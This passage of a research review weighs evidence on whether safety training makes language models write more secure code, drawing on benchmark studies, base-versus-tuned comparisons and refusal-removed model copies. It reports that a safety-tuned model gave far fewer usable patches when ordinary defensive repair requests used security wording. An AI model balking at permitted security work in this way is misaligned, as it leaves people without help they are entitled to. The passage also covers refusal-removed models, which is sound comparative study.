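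The ranking also depends on the tasks. StarCoder2 had the lowest rate of insecure code among the eight models on SecCodePLT but the highest on Meta's CyberSecEval. CodeLlama-34B had a lower rate than CodeLlama-7B on SecCodePLT and SecurityEval but a higher one on CyberSecEval. That fits the suspicion that models score worse on Meta's tasks when they are better at predicting insecure code, although a five-point difference on 321 tasks could be chance.

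GPT-4o's code was flagged about twice as often as that of its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on two of the three benchmarks. Yan and colleagues treat the link between newer models and more flaws as a hypothesis, because training data and tuning also changed between generations.

Santos de Moura and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running the code. They used CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues with 119 tasks that cover 31 types of weakness in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. In each task the model receives part of a source file, with a function's name and inputs, a comment on what it should do and the libraries it may import, and writes the body of the function. Their prompts do not ask for secure code.

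The study covered 32 models from seven families. Google's and OpenAI's models are proprietary, while Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax publish their weights. The set included three successive flagships from each family, such as GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026), and smaller or cheaper "compact" models where the family had them. At 100 attempts per task, the models wrote 380,800 programs.

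On CWEval, the newest flagship in every family was more likely than the oldest to write a program that both worked and passed the security test on a single attempt. This is the opposite of what Meta's correlation suggested. The gain may be inflated, because CWEval is older than most of the models and its tasks may have been in their training data.

Comparisons of flagship and compact models gave a similar result. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 11 pairs, each from the same family and stage, at both one and 50 attempts per task. The functionality-security gap did not differ significantly in 13 of the 22 comparisons. The compact model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine, so the weaker model of a pair was rarely the more secure one.

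Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the exception. Its gap at one attempt was about five points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but Flash came out six months later, so it may have benefited from newer training.

A weak model can also have a narrow gap between the numbers of working and secure programs it writes. GLM 4.7 Flash, Z.ai's compact model, had almost the same gap as the company's flagship, but only because it wrote fewer of both, by a similar amount. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote fewer secure programs than its flagship while writing nearly as many working ones.

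### Whether security improves more slowly than function

The functionality-security gap narrows when the share of a model's code that both works and is secure rises by more percentage points than the share that works. Santos de Moura and colleagues estimated how the gap in each family's later flagships differed from the gap in its first. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with "n.s." meaning not statistically significant.

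| Family | Middle model, *k* = 1 | Newest, *k* = 1 | Middle model, *k* = 50 | Newest, *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5 | −17.5 | −18.1 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | −1.1 (n.s.) | −9.4 | −11.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | +1.0 (n.s.) | −5.6 | −0.2 (n.s.) | −8.5 |
| Qwen | +0.5 (n.s.) | −5.0 | +7.4 | −3.3 (n.s.) |
| Z.ai | −1.4 (n.s.) | −4.6 | +4.2 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | +0.5 (n.s.) | −3.7 | +3.6 | n.s. |
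| Google | −6.5 | −2.7 (n.s.) | −11.4 | −10.7 |

With one attempt per task, the gap narrowed significantly by the newest model in six of the seven families, as security rose by more points than function. This is partly because most of the older models already wrote working code for a large share of the tasks, so function had little room to rise. Some of the smaller changes may also be due to chance, since 28 comparisons should produce one or two false positives at the usual 5% threshold.

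None of the families closed the gap, which at one attempt still ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A programmer who takes Gemini's first answer to one of these tasks has a 28% chance of getting code that works but fails the security test.

How much Google's models improved in security depends on the measure. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, func@1 rose from 0.69 to 0.94, while the gap between func@1 and func-sec@1 narrowed only slightly, from about 0.31 to 0.28. These figures imply that func-sec@1 rose by about 28 points, from about 0.38 to 0.66.

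The share of working programs from Google's models that failed the security test fell from about 45% (0.31 out of 0.69) to about 30% (0.28 out of 0.94) with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap barely changed because Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote many more working programs.

OpenAI's gap narrowed far more, from about 0.30 for GPT-4o to about 0.10 for GPT-5, because security rose several times as much as function. It then widened slightly, to 0.13, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

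Cannavale and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same tasks. They tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten attempts per task, and described the proprietary models' progress as "marginal", at about five points. That figure fits only the early upgrades. By their own estimates, the gap narrowed by 4.7 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, but by 21.6 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2. For Claude, it narrowed by 12.9 points from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5.

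The two studies largely agree on OpenAI's models. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that the gap at one attempt fell from 0.36 to 0.14 in the earlier study and from 0.30 to 0.13 in theirs.

The two studies disagree about models with open weights. Cannavale and colleagues found no significant change across four versions of Llama and contrasted this stagnation with the progress of the proprietary models. In the larger study, all five open-weight families narrowed the gap significantly at one or both numbers of attempts, and DeepSeek did better than Google at both. Santos de Moura and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of families. Llama was the only open-weight family in the earlier study, so its stagnation is weak evidence about the others.

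Other evidence suggests slower progress. Elgedawy, Sadik and colleagues (2024), in *Occasionally Secure*, followed nine chat platforms from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families on tasks for an online shop. By the last of three rounds, in March 2025, every platform produced working code for every task after requests for revisions, but the number of vulnerabilities had not fallen consistently. The researchers checked security with CodeQL and a manual review. They tested whole products, so a change in the results could come from the software around the model.

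Veracode's average flaw rate has barely changed either. In October, Veracode (2025) found a clear improvement only in OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models (models that work through a problem in text before they answer). According to Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*, GPT-5.5 passed 68% of the security checks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 70%.

These results conflict less with CWEval's than they seem to. Veracode's average covers more than 100 models, including many small and old ones, so it can stay flat while the best models improve. The change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is only one upgrade, and OpenAI's recent models also improved little on CWEval.

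Veracode contrasts the two-point overall gain in the security of ordinary code with a much larger gain in OpenAI's own tests of hacking ability. Between the same two models, the score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, rose from 47.9% to 73.5%.

The pass rate rose from 70% to 85% in Python but did not improve in C# or Java, a difference the total does not show. The 2025 version of the benchmark had 80 tasks in four languages, or about 20 per language. If the newer version is of similar size, the apparent 15-point jump in Python would be about three tasks.

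### Flaws that return and flaws that persist

An average can improve while particular weaknesses get worse. The clearest case in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues is CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption, which became more common in the flagships of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The task involves searching a text for a pattern that the caller supplies. Older models wrote a plain text search, while the newest ones treated the pattern as a regular expression, a small language for describing text. In Python, the difference can be as small as this:

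```python
found = pattern in text            # plain search
found = re.search(pattern, text)   # regular expression
```

Regular expressions let the user search for more than fixed strings, but some patterns take very long to check. If an attacker submits `(a+)+$` as the pattern and forty letter a's followed by an exclamation mark as the text, Python tries many ways to divide up the a's. The number of ways grows exponentially with the number of a's, so the search can take hours. A reviewer who ignored security would probably consider the newer code an improvement, because it does more.

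Both longitudinal studies found that OpenAI's newer models did worse on out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), in which a program reads memory outside the area set aside for its data. Cannavale and colleagues found this flaw in no working programs from GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in every working program from GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They blame the newer models' more elaborate code, such as complicated pointer arithmetic.

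Gemini 3.1 Pro's code had more integer overflows (CWE-190), where a number grows too large for the space that holds it, than that of its predecessor, which had almost none. Its rate was the highest among the newest models of all the families. Eval injection (CWE-95), in which a program executes a user's input as code, also reappeared in its code. Among compact models, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined most closely.

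It is unclear how much these reversals show, because several weaknesses are tested with only one or two tasks. Most of the rates that Cannavale and colleagues report for single weaknesses are close to 0% or 100%. For integer overflow, GPT-4o's rate is 100%, while the model before it and the two after it are at 0%. A change in how a model solves one task can look like the loss of a whole security skill. The regular-expression result is more convincing because Santos de Moura and colleagues read samples of the code and found the same cause in three families.

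Qwen 3 Coder, which Alibaba specialised for programming, was the least secure of the three Qwen flagships on six of the 16 weaknesses. The next flagship did better on all six. With one attempt per task, Qwen 3 Coder's overall gap was about the same as its predecessor's. With 50 attempts it was 7.4 points wider, so there were probably more tasks on which Qwen 3 Coder never produced a secure solution.

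Extra training on code might explain this, for the same reasons as with Code Llama. But Qwen 3 Coder also answered without reasoning first, unlike the flagships before and after it. Moonshot's code-specialised Kimi K2.7 Code, which does reason, had a slightly narrower gap at one attempt than the family's first model, so specialising in code does not always make a model's code less secure.

Two weaknesses hardly improved. In log injection (CWE-117), an attacker puts a line break into a message so that the rest appears in the log as a separate, forged entry. In HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), line breaks in a header let the attacker control the rest of a web server's response. In both studies, nearly all working programs on these tasks were insecure. Log injection remained a pronounced weakness in Veracode's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

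Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same omission across model families. The Python programs write a line such as `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"` to the log without removing line breaks from the message. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) argues that current models struggle with log injection because preventing it requires tracking user input through an application. That cannot be the main obstacle on CWEval, where the input and the log entry are in one short function. GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs against response splitting, which requires the same precaution, so models can learn to take it.

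The same weakness can be common in one programming language and rare in another. A program that verifies signed login tokens should specify which signing algorithm it accepts. Across all 32 models, 73% of working Go programs and 71% of working C programs failed the security test for this, but only 4% of working Python programs did. Python's library requires the programmer to specify an algorithm when decoding a token, so nearly every Python program does.

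The models' code for loading data from YAML files (CWE-502) was much less secure in Python than in JavaScript. The Python prompt imports an unsafe loader, and 80% of the working Python programs were insecure. None of the JavaScript programs were, because their YAML library is safe by default. A model with a general habit of avoiding harm should depend less on the library or the prompt, but these models had varying amounts of harmlessness training and none served as a control.

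### Whole applications and coding agents

CWEval's tasks are single functions, but programmers now ask models for much more at once. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) gives models 392 tasks, each requiring a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server. The benchmark tests whether the application works and then attacks it. According to a summary by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the attacks succeeded on around half of the working applications.

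Newer results look better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) ran 28 of BaxBench's scenarios three times. Direct calls to a model produced 26, 21 and 27 working applications, of which 17, 18 and 23 (65% to 86%) withstood every attack. The study is about supplying security requirements to models, so its rates may not apply to ordinary requests. The rates also vary so much between runs that 28 scenarios can reveal little about a small improvement.

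A model can score low on BaxBench for reasons other than poor security. *SecPI* (2026) reports that reasoning models that are otherwise good at programming do very badly on it, perhaps because they must write an entire application in one answer from a formal description of its interface. To get a measurable signal, the researchers first trained their models on 6,776 tasks in BaxBench's format. A newer model could gain many points just by learning that format.

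Coding agents are programs that let a model read a project's files, edit them and run commands over many steps. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduces SusVibes, a test of these agents. Each task asks for a feature that a human programmer once built with a vulnerability and later repaired. The task description explains what the feature should do without mentioning the security problem, and tests then check whether the code works and whether it avoids the vulnerability. Like CyberSecEval, SusVibes takes its tasks from people's past mistakes, so the failure rate will be higher than in everyday programming. Unlike CyberSecEval, it gives an agent no credit for matching the insecure original.

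The security company Endor Labs ran the same models inside different agent software in 2026, again on real-world tasks. Its results for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were:

| Agent software | Model | Functional | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 23.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 61.5% | 20.1% |
| Cursor | Opus 4.7 | 91.1% | 22.9% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 | 87.2% | 20.1% |

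Switching GPT-5.5 from Codex to Cursor raised its functional score by about 26 points but its security score by only 3.4. Most of the additional working code still failed on security.

Upgrading Codex from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised its security score slightly in both sets of Endor Labs' figures. The score rose from 17.3% to 20.1% in one set, and from 21.8% to 22.4% on the leaderboard in the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*.

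The security of an agent's code depends partly on the web framework it uses. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had both agents build the same web application in 12 sessions and ran 33 attacks on the results. They attribute most of the differences in scores to the frameworks, much as Python's library prevented the token flaw in CWEval. An agent's security score can therefore change when it picks a different framework, even if the model is no better at writing secure code.

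### What changes between two releases

None of this evidence isolates the effect of harmlessness training. A company may change a model's size, training data, use of reasoning, harmlessness training and any training in secure coding from one flagship model to the next. Companies seldom publish enough detail to separate the effects of these changes.

The longitudinal studies do limit how much reasoning and model size can explain. Reasoning cannot account for all of the progress, because Cannavale and colleagues switched it off for GPT-5.2 and still found a much narrower gap than for GPT-4 Turbo. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the gap also narrowed across DeepSeek's three flagships, which all answered without reasoning. An increase in size is not always necessary either. DeepSeek V3 and V3.2 both have 671 billion parameters, yet V3.2's gap at 50 attempts was 11.4 points narrower.

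Refusals are also unlikely to distort the latest results much. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working code in 94% of its attempts, so refusals and broken programs together made up at most 6%.

Training in secure coding is harder to rule out. Veracode cites products such as OpenAI's Codex Security and the security review in Anthropic's Claude Code as signs that companies now deliberately work on secure coding. If OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to write secure code, that training could have caused much of the model's improvement on CWEval, whether or not harmlessness training contributed.

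Llama 4, however, offers a small hint that work on preventing misuse does not make code more secure. Cannavale and colleagues note that Meta's documentation describes extensive red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, to keep the model from enabling catastrophic cyberattacks. Despite this work, Llama 4 Scout's gap did not differ significantly from Llama 3's, and all of its working programs on the path-traversal and cross-site-scripting tasks were insecure. But Llama 3 also had safety tuning, and Scout differs from it in size and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of additional harmlessness training.

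If a company adds harmlessness training and secure-coding examples in the same release, comparing that release with the previous one won't show how much each contributed. If the new model writes secure code ten percentage points more often, the examples could account for the whole gain, or they could have added 15 points while the harmlessness training took away five.

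## Comparisons of safety-tuned models with base and less restricted ones

Researchers can also compare models that have had different amounts of safety training. In these studies, models with more safety training usually write code that is about as secure as the others' or somewhat more secure. But the models in each comparison also differ in some other way, such as their size, the rest of their tuning or their ability to follow a required format.

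### Five models and 55 neutral requests

*Exploring the Generation and Detection of Weaknesses in LLM Generated Code* (Vasiliauskas, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, addresses the question directly. Vasiliauskas gave five open-weight models 55 coding requests, each built around one type of weakness. Each task could be done safely or unsafely, and most requests did not push the model towards the unsafe way. For example, one asked for code that queries a SQL database using a value from the user.

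Vasiliauskas read every answer and marked it secure, insecure or unclear, considering only the weakness the request was based on. Vasiliauskas classified the models by whether their documentation described training to be helpful, honest and harmless. Only Llama 3 met all three criteria. Dolphin, which its developer trained to be uncensored, was the only model in the "not aligned" class.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Alignment | Secure answers |
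|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 70 | Aligned | 47% |
| Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral 8x7B | 56 | Not aligned | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 176 | Not specified | 41% |
| Phind CodeLlama 34B | 34 | Not specified | 31% |
| StarCoder2 15B Instruct | 15 | Not specified | 21% |

Vasiliauskas found no visible link between alignment and secure code. None of the models refused a request, so refusals did not inflate the figures.

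The comparison that matters most is between Llama 3 and Dolphin, and it is imprecise. With 55 prompts, the 95% margin of error on Llama 3's score is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{55}} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13 percentage points either way. The margin on the difference between the two models is wider, about 19 points if their answers are independent. Llama 3's two-point lead amounts to a single answer. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 17 points in Dolphin's favour to 21 points in Llama 3's. Both models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might narrow this range, but probably not to a few points.

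The models also differ in size. The secure share rose with the number of parameters for every model except Mixtral, so Llama 3 might have had a slightly higher secure share than the smaller Dolphin even without harmlessness training. But Dolphin and Mixtral are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and Vasiliauskas notes that total size may not be a meaningful measure for them.

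Dolphin is a version of Mixtral 8x7B that its developer tuned for code. The closest comparison would be Mistral's own instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x7B, but the thesis tested Mistral's much larger 8x22B model instead. Dolphin scored four points higher, a difference well within the margin of error.

The marking is also limited because Vasiliauskas did not test whether the programs worked and cut answers off at 512 tokens. A few requests also nudged the models towards a flaw, such as one for C code that frees the memory a pointer refers to but still needs the pointer afterwards.

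The results for individual weaknesses are even less reliable, because each weakness was tested with one request. One request was for code that calculates a price from the number of items a customer enters. Four models wrote code that accepted negative numbers, so a customer could order minus three items and reduce the bill. Only StarCoder2 added a check for this, though it was the least secure of the five models overall.

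In the thesis, the uncensored model Dolphin did not do far worse than Llama 3, so training to refuse harmful requests is probably not the main thing keeping flaws out of the code a model writes.

### Warnings without more secure code

Vasiliauskas recorded warnings separately from security, and alignment did seem to affect how often models gave them. Dolphin and the smaller models warned users less often about possible dangers in the code, and StarCoder2, which returned little besides code, never did. When asked for code that checks from a cookie whether a user is logged in, Llama 3 warned that its example was simplified and recommended an established authentication library. Such advice makes a program safer only if the programmer follows it.

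Some answers did not fit the pattern. One request was for code to store a database password in a configuration file. Dolphin's answer included a warning that the design could be unsafe, while Llama 3's described it as "a great way to keep your credentials secure" and included no warning.

Harmlessness training may teach a model to add cautions to its answers. But StarCoder2 left out explanations of every kind, so its lack of security cautions may reflect only a terse style. Five models are too few to separate the effect of harmlessness training from that of style.

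Even safety-tuned chat models often missed flaws in code that users showed them. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 on 300 questions containing insecure code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. People on the site had pointed out the flaw in half of the questions. The models warned about the flaws in only 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

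In one example, a programmer was downloading a list of web pages and wanted to know why stray characters appeared at the end of each address. The code also contained the setting `verify=False`, which turns off the check of the server's identity. An attacker on the network could impersonate the server and read or change the data. All three models explained and fixed the stray characters, but none mentioned the setting.

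When the models did warn, they often explained more than the human answers did about the cause of a flaw, how an attacker could exploit it and how to fix it. Adding a short request to address security vulnerabilities produced more warnings on a sample of 50 questions, but the models still did not always warn. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may warn more often. Sajadi and colleagues did not compare them with a base model, so their results do not show whether safety training increased the number of warnings.

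Many warnings are too general to be much use. Sajadi and colleagues examined 102 technical conversations with ChatGPT that mentioned security. In 54, the remarks were broad, such as advice to consider additional security measures, and only 48 included any detail about implementation. A broad remark would count as a warning in a study like Vasiliauskas's, but the shop's programmer wouldn't learn from it to replace the joined SQL query.

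Sometimes a model gives security advice instead of code. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), a study of generated C and C++ programs, found 22 cases in which Llama 2 7B wrote no code after a prompt told it to act as a secure-code assistant, compared with one case without that role. The study also ranks Llama 2 as the best of the Llama family at writing secure code. The missing programs may have contributed to that ranking, because the study's static analysers could not flag anything in an answer without code.

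### Base models and their tuned versions

Comparing a base model with the instruction-tuned version made from it controls for size and original training data. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested four base models and six instruction-tuned ones, all open-weight with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The models completed 700 ordinary Python tasks, and a combination of detectors checked the code for weaknesses of at least medium severity.

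On these tasks, between 1.7% and 5.1% of each model's outputs were vulnerable. The average was 4.3% for the base models and 3.3% for the tuned ones, but the groups overlapped, and a tuned model, StarCoder2-Instruct, had the highest rate. On a second set of 700 tasks, which included an explicit instruction to do something insecure, the rates ranged from 77.4% to 92.3%, with averages of 86.5% for the base models and 84.5% for the tuned ones.

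Three of the base models had a tuned sibling in the study. These are their shares of vulnerable outputs:

| Pair | Ordinary tasks, base | Ordinary tasks, tuned | Insecure instruction, base | Insecure instruction, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 4.7% | 3.0% | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 3.6% | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0 3B | 4.4% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 84.1% |

The tuned version had a lower rate of vulnerable outputs in every pair and on both sets of tasks. On the ordinary tasks, the three base models produced 96 vulnerable outputs in 2,100 attempts, and their tuned versions produced 58. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance. Among the individual pairs, only the one from IBM's Granite family differs clearly, and the other two differences could be due to chance.

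This is some evidence that later training made these models' code slightly more secure, but it doesn't show which part of that training was responsible. A model that has learned from thousands of good sample answers might write more secure code without having seen a harmful request. To separate the effects of instruction tuning and harmlessness training, researchers need to tune the same base model in different ways and compare the results.

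Munir and colleagues point out that most of their ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a vulnerability. That helps explain why their rates are so much lower than those in Vasiliauskas's thesis, where every request targeted a weakness. It also makes any difference between base and tuned models harder to detect. A training effect that halves the number of flaws would be important in a web application, but on these tasks it would lower the rate by only about two percentage points.

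The jump from about 4% to about 85% is partly due to the change in tasks, as well as the insecure instruction. The second set consisted of web code that passes user input to a sensitive operation, so it offered far more opportunities for flaws. Comparing base and tuned models on the same set avoids this problem. On the second set, the group averages differed by two points, with a 90% confidence interval from 5.5 points in one direction to 9.5 in the other.

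The second comparison mainly tests whether models obey instructions that call for vulnerable code. The tuned models did in most cases, so whatever harmlessness training they had received rarely prevented it. But Munir and colleagues left out closed models and models with heavy safety training, which are the most likely to behave differently.

A larger difference appears in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), which introduces a family of models called CyberPal 2.0, tuned to answer questions about cybersecurity. According to the paper, the researchers trained these models directly from base models. They then ran Meta's CyberSecEval on each one and on the developer's official post-trained model of the same size. The table gives the share of tests in which Meta's detector found nothing:

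| Model | Autocomplete, official | Autocomplete, CyberPal | Instruction, official | Instruction, CyberPal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78.8% | 76.1% | 80.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.4% | 72.8% | 79.8% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.5% | 73.3% | 74.5% | 66.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.3% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 64.0% |

The official models passed more tests in all eight comparisons. Their average lead was about 4 points on autocomplete prompts and 9 points on instruction prompts, which are closer to what a programmer would ask a chat model. If the researchers used Meta's full set of about 1,900 prompts of each kind, most of these differences are too large to be due to chance.

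Meta's finding that models better at coding scored worse is unlikely to explain the gap. The official models went through general post-training, while the CyberPal models learned mainly from cybersecurity material, so the official models are probably better at coding. If Meta's pattern held, they would have failed more tests than the CyberPal models, but they failed fewer.

According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, the official models received further training to give safer responses, including when they write code. If so, their developers may have taught them secure coding directly, and the gap would not show that learning to refuse attackers improved their code. The cybersecurity material could also have made the CyberPal models' code less secure. The two versions share only their pretraining, so the gap combines the effects of everything either set of developers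 did afterwards.

### Repairing flaws after removing refusals

A chat model and its refusal-removed copy share the training that followed pretraining, so comparing them should involve fewer other differences than comparing a chat model with its base model. *Willing but Unable* (2026) found that refusal and the ability to write a particular flaw are separable in code models, so a copy that seldom refuses may be no better at the task it has stopped refusing.

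*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight chat model from Google, with a publicly released copy modified to remove refusals. Some of the tests were also run on a pair based on Qwen3.6 27B. The tasks came from defensive security work and involved finding, explaining or repairing a flaw in existing code. Repairing code differs from writing a new program, but it does test whether a model can produce code that works and resists an attack.

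In the repair test, each model tried to fix 59 known flaws in Java projects. Li and colleagues worded every request in three ways, which gave 177 attempts per model. The neutral wording asked for an ordinary code review, the second added that the user had permission to inspect the code, and the third used professional security terms such as "exploitability". Each patch then went through five checks:

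| Patches that passed each check | Safety-tuned, all wordings | Refusal-removed, all wordings | Safety-tuned, neutral | Refusal-removed, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) | 32 | 40 |
| Applied to the project | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) | 29 | 38 |
| Compiled | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) | 11 | 19 |
| Blocked the known attack | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) | 3 | 2 |
| Passed full validation | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) | 2 | 1 |

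The refusal-removed model produced 58 patches that compiled, compared with 16 from the safety-tuned model, but most of the compiled patches from both models left the flaw in place. The known attack failed against 12 of the refusal-removed model's compiled patches (21%) and 3 of the safety-tuned model's (19%).

Among patches that compiled, those from the two models were about equally likely to block the attack. This is consistent with harmlessness training affecting how often a model delivers working code but not how secure that code is. The evidence is thin because only 16 of the safety-tuned model's patches compiled, so the true rate at which its compiled patches block the attack could easily be 5% or 45%.

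The safety-tuned model gave fewer usable answers, and a smaller share of them compiled (30% against 48%). At its 30% rate, 120 usable answers would have produced about 36 compiled patches instead of 16. That would close roughly half of the 42-patch gap between the models. The rest of the gap comes from patches that did not apply or compile.

It is unclear how many of the unusable answers were refusals. The researchers counted an answer as usable if their software could extract a patch from it, so refusals and badly formatted patches both counted as unusable. Bad formatting must have been common, because even with neutral wording the refusal-removed model gave no usable patch for 19 of the 59 flaws, and a model altered to stop refusing is unlikely to have refused a third of ordinary review requests.

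The effect of wording points more strongly to safety training. The safety-tuned model's usable answers fell from 32 with neutral wording to 13 when the request mentioned permission and 8 when it used security terms. It blocked no attacks with either of those wordings. The code, the flaws and the model were the same each time, so the wording must have caused the drop. The refusal-removed model still averaged 40 usable answers across those two wordings, the same as with neutral wording.

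Outright refusal does not fully explain the drop, because the same wordings barely affected how often the safety-tuned model discussed flaws. About 97% of its answers in the diagnosis tests were usable. The model may have been less inclined to change code than to comment on it, or the security wording may have led it to write an explanation where the software expected a patch.

With the neutral wording, which is the closest to an ordinary programmer's request, the safety-tuned model fully repaired two Java flaws and the other model repaired one. Li and colleagues repeated the neutral test on 71 Python flaws, where the safety-tuned model repaired six and the other five, and on 65 flaws in C and C++, where it repaired seven and the other four. Across all 195 flaws, the safety-tuned model repaired 15 and the other model 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

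The safety-tuned model also gave more usable patches in Python (68 against 61) and in C or C++ (62 against 54), so its low output in the main Java test does not come from a general inability to repair code.

The diagnosis results were mixed. Across the three wordings, the safety-tuned Gemma correctly judged whether code was vulnerable in 58.4% of cases, against 57.2% for its refusal-removed copy. With neutral wording, it also named the type of weakness more often (23% against 18%). But the refusal-removed copy's first guess at the vulnerable line was correct slightly more often (10.1% against 9.0%).

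In the Qwen pair, the refusal-removed model did better overall on all three tasks. It named the type of weakness in 15.8% of cases, against 13.5% for the safety-tuned original. The safety-tuned model's small lead on the simpler diagnoses in the other model family therefore did not recur in Qwen, and the Qwen results do not support the idea that removing refusals damages security knowledge.

### Whether the difference is specific to security

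If removing refusals changes a model's general skills, the altered copy could do better or worse on security tasks for reasons unrelated to harmlessness training. Li and colleagues did not test ordinary bug repair, which would have revealed such a change. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) included ordinary coding tasks as a control.

They ran four chat models and a less restricted version of each as agents, which read files and used tools to find and report planted flaws in small programs. Each model attempted 30 security tasks five times. As a control, it also made 100 attempts at ordinary coding tasks, such as finding a faulty condition or repairing a short function. The table combines the two sets of control tasks:

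| Model | Security, safety-tuned | Security, less restricted | Ordinary coding, safety-tuned | Ordinary coding, less restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1% | 0% |

The safety-tuned Gemma models did worse on the security tasks than the models they were compared with, but the gap was even wider on the control tasks, which involved coding unrelated to security. This undermines the case that safety training suppresses security work in particular. The larger safety-tuned Gemma refused none of the security tasks. In one case it read the right file and wrote a plausible report but named the wrong function. Telling it that the work was authorised did not help.

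David and Gervais had set four conditions for calling an effect specific to security. The Gemma pairs did not meet one of them, because they showed a comparable gap in ordinary coding.

A score of 0 out of 100 on small coding tasks is also unlikely to reflect Gemma's programming ability, since the same official 31B model repaired several real flaws for Li and colleagues. The format in which an agent has to request tools is a more likely cause. In a trial with strict formatting rules, the safety-tuned Gemma failed all 50 runs because of tool errors, while the less restricted version had one such failure. David and Gervais then loosened the rules for their main test, which removed those errors from the matched runs, but the official model still did not succeed.

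The less restricted Llama, by contrast, had more tool errors than the original model, with 124 in its 150 security runs against 35 for the original. Outside developers had made both this model and the less restricted Gemmas, and their changes evidently affected more than refusals, though in different directions. Similarly, a model that writes less secure code after its refusals are removed might have lost general skill, and one that writes more secure code might just be better at returning an answer in the required form.

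The same doubt applies to part of the Java repair result. The refusal-removed Gemma produced compiled patches at a higher rate even with neutral wording, so its lead could come from a general change in how it writes or formats code. The safety-tuned model's fall from 32 usable answers to 8 is stronger evidence of a safety effect because it does not depend on comparing two models.

David and Gervais's control tasks come close to testing this question because they gave ordinary coding requests to pairs of models from the same lineage. But the researchers scored only whether the agent completed each task, not whether its code had security flaws.

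## Ordinary instruction tuning compared with training for secure code

Researchers who train models themselves can start from one base model and change only the training data. He et al. (2024) did this with SafeCoder, a method that adds examples of secure coding to instruction tuning. They made two tuned versions of each of six base models, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters. One version was trained on ordinary instructions, and the other on the same instructions plus pairs of secure and insecure programs. The models are small and old by current standards, but the design separates the effect of general tuning from the effect of security training, which comparisons of released models cannot do.

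### Six base models in three versions

Each version wrote 100 programs for each of 60 coding tasks. He and colleagues discarded programs that would not parse or compile, then used CodeQL to look for the weakness that each task targeted. These are the shares of secure programs:

| Base model | Untuned | Ordinary instructions | Ordinary instructions plus security examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% |
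| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% |
| Mean | 58.6% | 65.0% | 91.0% |

Ordinary tuning raised the secure share by about 6.5 points on average, and the security examples raised it by another 26.

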